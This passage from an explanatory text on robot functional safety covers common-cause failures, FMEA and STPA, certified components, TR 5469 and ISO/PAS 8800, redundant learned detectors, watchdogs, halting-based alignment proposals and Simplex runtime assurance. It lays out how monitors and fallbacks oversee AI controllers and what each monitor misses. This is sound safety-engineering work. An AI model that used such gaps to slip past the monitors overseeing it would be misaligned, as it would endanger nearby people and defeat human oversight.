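There is less direct evidence for the third premise, because none of these experiments compared how one unchanged model stops two different machines. Some of the support comes from mechanics. With its lift raised, the warehouse robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared without tipping. If the same model runs on a taller version whose centre of gravity is 1.25 metres above the floor instead of 1 metre, the tipping limit is just below 2 metres per second squared, so the same braking command starts to tip the robot over.

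Experiments with humanoids support the same conclusion. The monograph describes AdaPT, a project in which a Unitree G1 humanoid serves at tennis. The robot's hand only had to hold the ball and release it, but when fitted with a heavier hand, the robot couldn't keep its balance during a professional-style serve. The researchers therefore tested that hand only with simpler movements.

Moving a model to different computing hardware or software can matter as much as changing the body. The survey reports tests of OpenVLA, another robot model, in which its developers stored the model's numbers at different precisions. It succeeded in 71.3% of real-robot trials at the original precision and 71.9% with 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which are more precise than 4-bit, it succeeded in only 58.1%. The developers attribute the drop to extra processing that slowed the model's responses and so changed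 the robot's behaviour. The trials measured task success rather than stopping, but a slower model would also delay any stop that depends on it.

### When one fault disables both the AI and its monitor

A designer who doesn't trust the AI may add a monitor that detects people and stops the robot independently. Suppose the monitor runs different software on a different computer but uses the AI's camera. If the camera freezes on an image of an empty aisle, both programs keep receiving that image, and neither can detect a person who enters the aisle. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several parts that the designer had counted as independent.

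Suppose, for illustration, that the AI and the monitor each miss a person once in 1,000 encounters, for unrelated reasons. Both would then miss the same person once in a million encounters. If the camera they share is also frozen in one encounter in 10,000, both miss the same person about 101 times in a million, roughly a hundred times as often as the designer calculated. Making the monitor ten times better only lowers the figure to about 100, because the camera causes almost all of these shared misses.

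Some shared dependencies are harder to see than a shared cable. A model that checks its own proposed movement using the same internal picture of the scene will probably repeat its mistake. The monograph therefore recommends checks based on separate evidence, such as force measurements or independent geometric calculations. On the warehouse robot, a laser scanner could cut the drive power without involving the AI computer, but it would still share the battery, and a drop in battery voltage can disable several systems together. Brakes that close when power fails would stop the robot in that case.

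### Finding dangerous paths part by part

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) is a way to look for such paths systematically. An analyst goes through the machine part by part, lists the ways each part can fail, and follows every failure through to its effect on the whole machine. Secci and Ceccarelli have done this for the camera of a self-driving vehicle, as Possenti and colleagues note. One row for the warehouse robot, set out vertically, could read:

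| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | Front camera |
| Failure mode | Repeats the last image |
| Possible cause | Fault in the camera's electronics or its driver software |
| Immediate effect | AI planner and monitor both receive an old image |
| Effect on the stop | Nothing demands a stop when a worker steps into the aisle |
| Existing detection | None, because images arrive at the normal rate |
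| Action | Number each new image and reject repeats; add a scanner that can stop the drives by itself |

The row shows the common cause only because the analyst followed the camera's signal to every part that uses it. If separate teams analyse the planner and the monitor, each team may write that the other team's part will catch the fault. The action also needs checking, because if the image sensor freezes while the camera's electronics keep numbering the images, the repeated images will pass as new.

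### Finding dangerous paths by control action

A machine can also hurt someone when no part has failed. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which starts from this possibility. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, attributes many modern safety problems to unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to controllers that learned their behaviour, and describes accidents as the result of inadequate control.

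Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the method into four steps. The analyst names the losses and hazards to prevent, then draws who or what controls each process and which feedback comes back. Next comes a list of unsafe control actions, and finally the scenarios that could produce them. An action is unsafe only in a context. In an example by Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, an automatic brake on an aircraft has to act after landing but creates a hazard if it acts during a normal take-off. They give four ways for an action to be unsafe, which become the columns of a table. For the warehouse robot's stop command, the row could be:

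| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Ended too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command from the safety controller to the drives | The robot keeps moving although a person has entered the stop zone | The robot brakes hard with its lift raised and tips over | The command comes when the person is already closer than the stopping distance | The robot sets off while a worker is still kneeling behind a shelf |

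The analyst then looks for possible causes of each entry. A stop command might be missing because the camera froze, or because the planner had the arm lift a large box that blocked the camera's view of the aisle. In the second case, the detector correctly reports that no person is visible, and the controller treats the aisle as empty, as its designers specified. An FMEA could examine the camera, detector and controller without finding a failed part. The remedy is a new requirement that the robot must distinguish a blocked view from an empty aisle, and slow down or stop when the view is blocked.

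Zhao and colleagues used STPA to choose when to flip bits. One of its rules was that accelerating is unsafe when the car is closing in on a vehicle less than, say, 2.5 seconds ahead. The car came too close in 42.25% of drives when they flipped bits at the moments STPA identified, compared with 31% when they chose moments at random and used the same search for harmful bits.

STPA can also miss hazards. According to the handbook, its diagrams do not usually show physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. Two sensor cables can look independent on the diagram but run through the same duct, where one sharp edge could cut both. An engineer who inspects the robot, or an FMEA that includes the duct as a part, is more likely to find this. It makes sense to use both STPA and FMEA on a machine that combines learned software with ordinary hardware.

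### Parts with their own certificates

Suppliers reasonably object that no assessment would ever be finished if each one had to begin with the transistors. A chip maker knows its product far better than a robot maker does, and can analyse it once for hundreds of customers. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, allows for this with the *safety element out of context*, which Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines as a safety-related element developed without a specific item in mind. AI computers now come with safety documents too. NVIDIA lists a safety manual, a TÜV Rheinland inspection report and an FMEA extended with diagnostics for its IGX Thor robot computer.

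This saves the robot maker from repeating work on the part's internals, but the supplier had to make assumptions about the machine around it. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the file for such a part states the timing, interfaces, environmental limits and outside safety mechanisms that the supplier assumed. The validation shows that the part meets its safety requirements under those assumptions.

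Whoever builds a part into a machine is responsible for checking the part's assumptions of use. Microchip, for example, requires the system integrator to verify and fulfil every one. It also defines a system as connecting at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator, so by that definition a certified chip is not a complete system. A diagram from NVIDIA (2026) likewise places the safety-related sensors and the final elements outside the computer.

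Suppose the manual for the warehouse robot's computer lists the assumption that an external circuit cuts the drive power within 50 milliseconds of losing the computer's regular "alive" signal. The computer's certificate remains valid even if nobody installs that circuit. The robot maker has to install it and measure how quickly it cuts the power, and the assessor has to see the result. If different companies supply the arm and the base, the contract should specify who does this for each part.

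An AI model could come with a similar file, stating the camera, mounting height, lighting and longest delay that its developer assumed. A verdict on the model would then be useful evidence, as long as the robot met those conditions. But nobody can be sure that the file lists every condition a learned model depends on. In one simulation, Suh and colleagues made the gripper's fingers invisible to the wrist camera but left the physics unchanged. Without joint-position readings, success fell from about 95% to 25.3% for π0.5, and to 12.7% for GR00T. A supplier might easily fail to list that the camera must show the robot's own fingers, and a customer who fits a different gripper could break that condition without knowing it.

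### What a new camera, tyre or payload reopens

A change to the hardware does not invalidate all the earlier evidence. A new camera, for instance, has no effect on the brakes. The team can limit the reassessment if it has recorded which parts and settings each result relied on.

The new camera does require the team to reassess everything that depends on images. The team has to remeasure how often the detector misses people, since the new images may differ in colour, sharpness or angle from those it was trained on. It also has to remeasure the delay from image to brake command and add a row to the FMEA for each way this camera can fail. If the monitor also uses the camera, its earlier results are out of date too.

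A robot's software may calculate its speed from how fast the wheels turn, so the result depends on the tyres' diameter. If new tyres are 5% larger in diameter and nobody updates the setting, the robot drives 5% faster than its software reports, and its braking distance grows by about 10%. Smoother tyres also lengthen the stop and may let the robot slide on a ramp, while grippier ones can let it brake hard enough to tip over. Changing the tyres therefore means reviewing the speed limit, the stopping distance and the tests on slopes.

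A change to a heavier or bulkier payload requires the most reassessment. It can raise the centre of gravity, overload the lift's brake and weaken the gripper's hold during a stop. It also makes the motors draw more current, which heats them and can lower the battery voltage just when the computer has to react. If the payload is large enough to block the camera, the person detector needs reassessing too, even though its code is unchanged.

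## Deciding what part the AI may play in the stop

The AI's part in the stop determines how much of the assessment the team must redo after retraining the model. If the AI only plans the robot's work, the team can retrain it and keep the existing evidence about the stop. If the AI also detects people, each retraining changes what triggers the stop. On a walking robot, a learned program may have to carry out the stop itself.

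### The AI does the work and a conventional circuit stops it

On the warehouse robot, the path from a laser scanner to the drive power could run like this:

1. The scanner sweeps a flat beam across the area in front of the base, just above the floor. It keeps two output wires live while its stop zone is empty. It switches both off when something enters the zone, when it detects a fault in itself, or when it loses power.
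2. A safety controller, a small computer that runs nothing else, reads both wires. If either goes dead, it orders the drives to brake.
3. After a fixed delay, the controller removes the signals that permit the drives to power their motors (safe torque off).
4. The brakes lose the current that holds them open, and springs close them.

The AI planner is outside this path and sends commands to the drives over a separate cable. Those commands can't move the motors once the permission signals are gone. The stop button and the watchdog are wired to the same safety controller. The stop path should not depend on the AI, because some of the faults that require a stop leave the AI crashed, frozen or confidently wrong.

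The assessor has to check that the AI computer cannot change the scanner's zones, reprogram the safety controller or reset a stop. The stop also has to work against the worst command the AI could send, such as full speed towards a person with the lift raised and the heaviest box on board. Because the stop doesn't depend on the AI, nobody has to prove anything about a neural network's accuracy. Existing standards cover every part of the stopping path, and the team can change the planner as often as it likes within the tested limits.

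The weak point is the scanner's limited detection. A beam just above the floor hits a worker's ankles but passes under someone leaning out from a shelf. The scanner also can't tell a person from a pallet, so the robot stops for both. If these stops become a nuisance, site staff may ask for a small change that lets the AI choose which objects the safety controller ignores. The AI then helps determine whether the robot stops, even though the wiring looks the same.

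Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, apply the same separation to refuelling ships with hydrogen. After a leak, their AI system estimates the leakage rate from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before it becomes flammable. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps when the measured concentration reaches the flammable limit, whatever the AI forecasts. A bad forecast may lead operators to intervene needlessly, but it does not disable the shutdown. But both systems use the same sensor readings, so the separation does not protect against a failed sensor.

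### The AI also detects the person

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes a robot much like this one. Cameras around a mobile warehouse platform feed a neural network, which estimates how far away everything in the image is. Ordinary software turns the result into a three-dimensional view, checks it for a safety violation and, if it finds one, sends the motor a protective stop. The network is the only learned part of any safety function on the platform, and the example assumes that the navigation software is isolated from it.

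The argument for this arrangement is that cameras can cover what a flat beam misses, including the worker leaning out from the shelf. But it requires much more proof of safety. ISO/IEC's list of questions includes what counts as a correct output, how well the training images match the place where the robot will work, and how the network's scores relate to the existing standards for safety sensors. The last question is difficult because a network can estimate the distance correctly for 99% of an image and be wrong about the 1% that shows a hand.

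Proving a detector's reliability by testing alone takes many tests. If a detector misses people with probability *p*, its chance of missing no one in *N* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)^*N*. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses this to derive the number of faultless tests a developer needs, which is about −ln(α)/*p*, where α is the accepted chance of passing a detector that is not good enough. To show with 95% confidence that the robot misses at most one person in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. The encounters also have to resemble those in the real warehouse, and strictly speaking the count starts again after each retraining. For the cameras of a self-driving car, the paper's most favourable estimate is 1.5 trillion labelled images, so it calls direct proof largely infeasible.

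Learned detectors are also less likely than conventional ones to stop the machine when they fail. When a safety scanner detects that its measurement is unreliable, it switches its outputs off and the robot stops. Doran (2020) points out in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* that most neural networks have no output for "don't know". They classify an unfamiliar image anyway, so a person detector may report an empty aisle. The designer therefore has to add a separate check that stops the robot when an image is doubtful.

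### The AI carries out the stop

A walking robot has to use its motors to lower itself safely to the floor. If a learned policy (a network that turns sensor readings into joint movements) keeps the robot upright, that policy or another controller has to manage the descent.

The evidence has to cover every condition in which a stop might begin, including when the robot is in mid-step, on a ramp or holding a box, and when somebody has just bumped into it. It also has to cover the faults that might prompt the stop, such as a weak motor or a failing joint sensor. The battery, computer, sensors and drives must keep working until the robot is down, so the robot must be fail-operational for those few seconds.

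A learned stop may be the best available way to bring a two-legged robot down safely. Balancing after a push is hard to program by hand, and a policy trained on many simulated falls might handle cases that a conventional routine can't. But if the policy crashes, the robot loses its balance and its means of stopping safely at the same time. A watchdog can detect the crash in milliseconds and still have no useful stop to trigger.

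A second controller that can only make the robot crouch would help if it took over early enough. For moving machines in general, ISO/IEC says the switch must happen while the backup can still reach a safe state, given the machine's inertia. Once a robot is falling, it is too late to switch, so the designer has to make the fall itself tolerable by building the robot shorter and lighter or by keeping people out of reach. A rigid robot 1.7 metres tall can hit anyone within about 1.7 metres of its feet, or further away if an arm is stretched out.

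### How TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI in two ways. One is by *usage level*, which describes the AI's role in safety. The right-hand column gives examples of these levels for the warehouse robot.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make automatic decisions | A network detects a worker and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but makes no automatic decisions | A network estimates brake wear and reports it to a technician |
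| B1 | Helps only to develop a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes code for the safety controller |
| B2 | Helps only to develop a function that makes no automatic decisions | An AI tool writes code for a display of past faults |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The planner picks routes through busy aisles, so the scanner has to stop the robot more often |
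| D | Stays outside the safety function, with enough separation to have no effect on it | A network reads box labels on a separate computer |

The *technology classes* describe how far existing functional safety standards can cover a technology. Developers can build and review Class I technology entirely under those standards. The standards only partly cover Class II technology, but developers can identify further methods to fill the gap. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. One component can contain several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III.

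An assessor considers the level and the class together. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class, and the AI may keep learning while the machine is in service. At all other levels, the AI must stop learning before the machine enters service, and TR 5469 offers no route for Class III. ISO/IEC puts the camera-based stop in its warehouse example at level A1 and in Class II. A learned balancing policy that performs the stop would also be at A1. It is probably Class III if its developers can't say what evidence would be enough to show that it can handle the pushes, floors and joint faults it might meet.

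Levels C and D are easy to confuse. Flehmig and colleagues' hydrogen forecast seems to fit level C better than level D, where they place it because the shutdown is independent of it. ISO/IEC's own example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the forecast is meant to help operators avoid a shutdown. The warehouse robot's planner also seems to fit level C, because the way it drives can multiply the number of times the scanner has to act.

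TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance and sets no binding requirements. Its planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will have three parts. Part 1 contains requirements for developers to use with the existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 gives examples. The vote on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. At the end of June the series was still a draft and its content could change, according to the announcement of Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* (2026), a webinar by a voting member of the working group. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still listed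 TS 22440 as a committee draft under development. In a talk abstract, the safety consultancy exida says the path is longer than first expected and asks whether the proposed methods suit the task or whether crucial ones are still missing.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for road vehicles

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024) adapts two existing road-vehicle safety standards to AI. It extends ISO 26262 to cover AI systems that malfunction, and ISO 21448 to cover those that work as built but perform too poorly. It applies whether the AI provides a driving function or serves as a safety mechanism for something else.

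The additions cover how developers derive safety requirements for the AI's outputs, analyse the training and test data for gaps that could cause harm, and keep re-evaluating the safety argument after the vehicles are on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 does not set detailed requirements for the product, because ISO considers the applications too varied and the technology too fast-moving. It also leaves the hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. An assessor therefore can't use a supplier's claim to have followed ISO/PAS 8800 to determine how often the person detector may fail, and still needs the project's own argument and figures. In February 2026, ISO (2026) listed proposals for two new parts, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements.

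### Two channels, votes and simple fallbacks

A designer who can't prove that one detector is good enough may add a second. This works best when the two fail for different reasons. Dim light can blind the warehouse robot's camera but not its laser scanner, which supplies its own light. If either can stop the robot, a person is in danger only when both fail together. Both will still miss a worker completely hidden behind a shelf.

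Two neural networks, either of which can stop the robot, might provide the same benefit at lower cost. If each misses one person in 100 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. By the formula above, the same assumption reduces the testing needed to support that claim from 30,000 faultless encounters for a single detector to about 370 for each network.

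Unfortunately, the misses are probably related. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks on simple image-recognition tasks and varied their training data, architecture and starting values. Even between the most diverse networks, the errors had a correlation close to 0.60, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. For two detectors with the same miss rate *p* and correlation ρ, the chance that both miss the same person is

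*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.01 and ρ at 0.6, that comes to 0.6%, or about 60 people in 10,000 instead of one. The designer had counted on the second network to remove 99% of the misses, but it removes only 40%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models made more similar mistakes, so the problem may be harder to solve by improving accuracy.

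Gottschalk and colleagues used small pictures of characters and everyday objects in their experiments and call their evidence preliminary, so the 0.6 figure isn't suitable for calculations about a real person detector. The likely cause applies there too, though. A dark, cluttered or unusual image tends to be hard for any network that learned from similar pictures. TR 5469 describes independently trained models as unlikely to go wrong on the same test cases, which looks too optimistic without measurements. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different errors, which could reduce the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse.

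Giving the networks different sensors reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to deliver the full saving in test data. The "sensors" in that experiment were different views of the same three-dimensional digits, so a camera and a laser scanner may do better. ISO/IEC also suggests using different development teams, labelling rules and computing hardware. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao, 2026) proposes metrics for picking detectors whose errors complement one another, and tests them on a vehicle in a driving simulator. However the networks are made to differ, the assessor should ask how many test cases both networks missed, because that number can't be calculated from their separate accuracy scores.

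How the machine combines its detectors also matters. In a majority vote among three, two that miss a kneeling worker outvote the one that detects her. A vote can also discard correct answers from language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly and at least one model was right on 98.4%. In a law exam there is no way to know which model is right, but a warehouse robot doesn't need to know which detector is right, because it can stop if any of them reports a person. Each detector adds its own false alarms, which is acceptable where a needless stop is harmless, but not for a car on a motorway. Voting can also hide a broken detector, because the other two keep outvoting it, so the machine has to report persistent disagreement.

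Redundancy can also take the form of a simple fallback controller beside a complex main one. The fallback only has to bring the robot to rest, not find boxes or plan routes, so engineers can write it by hand and check it thoroughly. It also works very differently from the AI. But the AI must then keep the robot within the limits of what the fallback can stop. With its lift raised, the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared without tipping. Ignoring any delay, it can stop within a distance *d* only if its speed is below √(2 × 2 × *d*), which is about 1.26 metres per second when it is 40 centimetres from an obstacle. If the AI approaches faster than that, the fallback can't stop the robot in time. The monitor that triggers the fallback therefore has to act before the robot reaches this limit, and ISO/IEC warns that capping each command separately is usually not enough for a machine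 with momentum. The limit can also be too strict, because an AI that may only do what the fallback would have done adds nothing.

### Whether learned detectors belong in safety functions

Functional safety engineers have traditionally wanted to keep learned components out of safety functions. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the software part of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI for functions at SIL 2 or above, and the standards for railways, process plants and machinery are equally strict. This is because AI can make software harder to understand, predict, test and check against its specification. Ladkin, a critic of the draft of TR 5469, adds in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review* (2022) that changing only the order of the training data can produce a network that behaves differently. If so, test results for one version are weak evidence of how the next will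 behave, even when developers train both on the same images.

The opposing argument is that only AI can detect some hazards. Flehmig and colleagues, who keep AI out of their own shutdown, concede that a conventional controller may not handle image data reliably. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that if he had to defend using AI in a safety function today, he would expect to be asked why he took the risk. One day, he adds, he might have to explain why he left AI out when it would have prevented an accident. He reports that some people think that day will never come, while others think it has already come for simpler applications.

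Much of the disagreement is about whether the hazard can be controlled without a learned detector. In a warehouse it often can. The operator can fence off an aisle or slow the robot down, and either measure may protect the leaning worker without detecting her. Nobody can fence off pedestrians from every street, so the case for learned detection is much stronger for a self-driving car. Even when a hazard requires a learned detector, the detector still has to be good enough, and if the evidence doesn't show that it is, the machine may have to stay out of that environment.

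If a machine can stop safely at any time, a workable compromise is to keep the robot's scanner and conventional circuit and let the learned detector trigger additional stops but never cancel one. ISO/IEC assigns level C to AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. The compromise holds only while nobody relies on the learned detector. If the site raises the robot's speed because it expects the cameras to detect people, the cameras have become part of the safety function. The assessor can check for this by removing the learned detector from the risk assessment. If the remaining measures no longer reduce the risk enough, the detector needs the full evidence for level A1.

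## Detecting at run time that the machine must stop

A *runtime monitor* watches the machine while it works and triggers the fallback when a set condition no longer holds. A learned detector that can add stops but not cancel them is one example. Most machines need several monitors because each detects only some of the reasons to stop.

### Watchdogs and the halting problem

A watchdog is the simplest monitor. Suppose the warehouse robot's AI program sends an "alive" signal to the safety controller every 20 milliseconds, and each signal resets a timer. If the timer reaches 50 milliseconds, the controller begins stopping the robot. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 7.5 centimetres in those 50 milliseconds.

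The watchdog doesn't have to work out whether the silent program will ever recover, which no general method could do. In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops for ever if the answer is "finishes" and finishes if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so it can't exist.

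A timer only has to check whether a signal arrives within 50 milliseconds, so the check never takes longer than that. It will sometimes stop a program that would have responded a millisecond later. This is usually worth accepting for a moving machine, because a response after ten seconds is as useless to a person in its path as no response.

The watchdog limits how long the robot can keep moving after its AI program stops sending signals, as long as the timer has its own clock and power supply. It doesn't check what the program produces, so it would have missed the irradiated network that kept labelling pictures "bird". A programmer can accidentally defeat a watchdog by sending the signal from a part of the program that keeps running when the planner freezes. It is safer to send the signal only after the planner has produced a new plan from a new image. Some watchdogs also trip when signals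 come too early, which catches a program stuck in a short loop.

### Machines built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply Turing's result to AI. They start from Rice's theorem, which extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every AI program, whether all its outputs will be acceptable. They propose building AI systems that are certain to halt, which would at least make the question decidable.

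A network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always halts. A language model that generates text until it produces an end marker might never halt, so developers cap the number of steps. Even with this cap, an agent program that calls the model repeatedly might not halt. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a counter for the whole system, or a model whose internal state forces it into a final condition after a limited number of steps.

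If an AI program has a fixed input size and is guaranteed to halt, a developer could in principle test every input. But a single greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, takes up 2,457,600 bits, so there are 2^2,457,600 possible images. The paper acknowledges that exhaustive testing is intractable and proposes checking each output as it appears. A "judge" program, in effect a runtime monitor, replaces any unacceptable output with an approved default. This works only if the judge is correct and every input has an acceptable default, and the paper assumes both. The second assumption may hold for a fixed arm with good brakes, but it fails for a humanoid that is already falling.

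Real computers have finite memory, so their behaviour is decidable in theory, but Melo and colleagues argue that checking one computer would take a much larger one, which would itself need checking. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive general AI infallibly, completely and tractably across all finite hardware configurations. These results rule out methods that work for every program, but an engineer can still prove something about one particular program, such as a short safety controller.

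The word "halt" can also mislead an assessor. In computing it means that a program finishes, but a robot can keep moving after that, as Hello Robot's Stretch did when it kept driving after its program had ended. Melo and colleagues say that halting does not guarantee alignment, and they offer no experiments. A step counter in the AI program can be useful for analysis, but the robot still needs a watchdog that acts on the motors.

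### What other monitors detect and miss

| Monitor | What it does on the warehouse robot | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | Stops the robot when the AI program falls silent | Wrong outputs that arrive on time |
| Plausibility check | Rejects readings that are impossible or change impossibly fast | Wrong readings that are possible, such as "aisle empty" |
| Sensor comparison | Checks the camera's distance against the laser scanner's | Errors common to both sensors |
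| Speed limit | Stops the robot if it exceeds 1.5 metres per second | A robot that drives into someone slowly |
| Force limit | Stops the arm if it presses too hard | All danger before contact, including a fast first impact |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | Flags images unlike the training data | Familiar-looking images that are out of date or that the network misreads |

A plausibility check can be as simple as rejecting out-of-range values. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), gives the example of a compass sensor that reports its heading as a 32-bit number. Such a number can be far larger than 360, so software should mark any value above 360 degrees as invalid. The check would still accept a reading of 90 degrees when the aircraft's actual heading is 180 degrees.

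Comparing sensors can reveal that one of them is wrong. If the warehouse robot's wheels lock on a wet floor, the wheel sensors report zero speed while the robot is still sliding, but an inertial sensor may show that it hasn't stopped. The disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong, but the robot can stop anyway. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, warns that redundant parts may share software, calibration or power. If a technician has calibrated two distance sensors against the same misplaced mark, both will report the same wrong distance.

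A monitor can check limits on speed and force without interpreting the scene, so these limits are comparatively easy to verify. But the checks depend on correct measurements. For example, a speed monitor that counts wheel turns needs the right tyre diameter.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs, or *out-of-distribution detection*, is meant to catch AI errors that occur when nothing has broken. A dark aisle or an unusual costume might trigger it. A frozen image of an empty aisle probably won't, because the network has processed thousands of similar images. A familiar-looking image doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, note that specially made patches or objects can cause a network to give a wrong answer with very high confidence. They list out-of-distribution detection as future work and use simpler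 monitors in their own system.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

Detecting danger is useful only if something can then take control. In the *Simplex architecture*, a monitor switches between a complex main controller and a simple fallback. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the architecture is meant to limit what the learned controller may do, because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

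ASTM turns this idea into requirements for unmanned aircraft under the name *runtime assurance*. Applied to the warehouse robot, one cycle could run like this:

1. An input manager checks the sensor data for range, freshness and consistency, and passes it to the monitor and the fallback controller.
2. The AI planner, which is the main controller, proposes a command.
3. The monitor checks whether the robot has crossed a trigger threshold.
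4. If it hasn't, a switch sends the AI's command to the drives. If it has, the switch connects the fallback controller, which brakes.
5. The fallback controller keeps the robot inside a set of outer bounds. If the robot crosses them, the whole arrangement has failed.
6. Once the robot is back inside the threshold, the monitor may return control to the AI, if the rules on restarting allow it.

The main controller can be a human pilot rather than an AI, as in one of ASTM's examples, a ground-collision avoidance system. When a crash is imminent, an autopilot takes over and steers the aircraft away from the ground, then returns control to the pilot once the flight path is clear. The US Air Force uses a system of this kind on its F-16 fighters.

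This arrangement lets a developer update the AI with fewer changes to the certification, but the developer must then prove that the other parts keep the machine safe. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the safety guarantee holds only if the fallback controller and the switching logic execute correctly in every control cycle. They therefore need their own watchdog. The ASTM standard does not cover hardware and software integration, so an assessor needs other evidence that one electrical fault can't disable both controllers.

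Nesti and colleagues built a version for a motor-driven arm that balances a pendulum. A small neural network was the main controller, and a conventional controller was the fallback. Both ran on one chip, and a hypervisor (software that divides a computer into isolated parts) kept them separate. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked how close the pendulum was to falling and, as a watchdog, whether the network had delivered a fresh output. The slowest of 10,000 measured responses, including the network's calculation, took 3.976 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control period.

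The isolation protects the fallback from a crash or a cyberattack on the AI's side, but not from a loss of power to the whole chip. The chip is also from the same family as the one that Memon and colleagues tested in a proton beam, where radiation stopped the processing several times. A robot that relies on this design would still need an external timer and brakes that close by themselves.

### Switching while the fallback can still succeed

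*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the *recoverable states* as a set of safe states that the machine never leaves if the fallback takes over in any of them. A state includes everything that affects the outcome, such as position and speed. The definition accounts for inertia, so a robot that hasn't hit anything yet may already be outside the set.

The warehouse robot driving straight towards a stationary shelf gives a one-dimensional example. Its state consists of its speed *v* and its distance *d* from the shelf. If the fallback brakes at *a*, the robot needs *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. It also travels *v* × *t*₁ during the delay *t*₁ between the decision and the start of braking. The state is recoverable if

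*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*) + *v* × *t*₁.

At 1.5 metres per second, with braking at 2 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the robot travels 15 centimetres during the delay and 56 while braking, or about 71 in total. The monitor has to act earlier than that because the robot keeps moving between checks. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes switching when the machine could leave the safe region within the next update period. With 30 checks a second, the robot covers another 5 centimetres between checks, so the monitor should act at about 76 centimetres. At lower speeds, the calculation also has to allow for the AI accelerating before the next check.

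If the monitor waited until the shelf was 50 centimetres away, the robot would hit it at about 0.9 metres per second, even if the fallback worked perfectly. The threshold also depends on how hard the robot can brake. If worn brakes or a slippery floor cut the deceleration to 1.5 metres per second squared and nobody updates the threshold, the robot can still hit the shelf at up to 0.75 metres per second.

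For most machines, the set of recoverable states has no simple formula. Nesti and colleagues approximated the pendulum's recoverable states with an ellipsoid, an oval region in four dimensions (two angles and their rates of change). From the pendulum's state they calculated an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The fallback took over when the index reached 1, and the network regained control only when the index fell below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching between the two controllers, which ASTM calls chattering.

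They tested the boundary by sampling it repeatedly in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no unrecoverable state inside it. They acknowledge that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. A full guarantee would also require the monitor to predict the next state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery between checks. They left out this prediction because computing time was short and their ellipsoid was conservative, and they report that the problem never occurred in their experiments.

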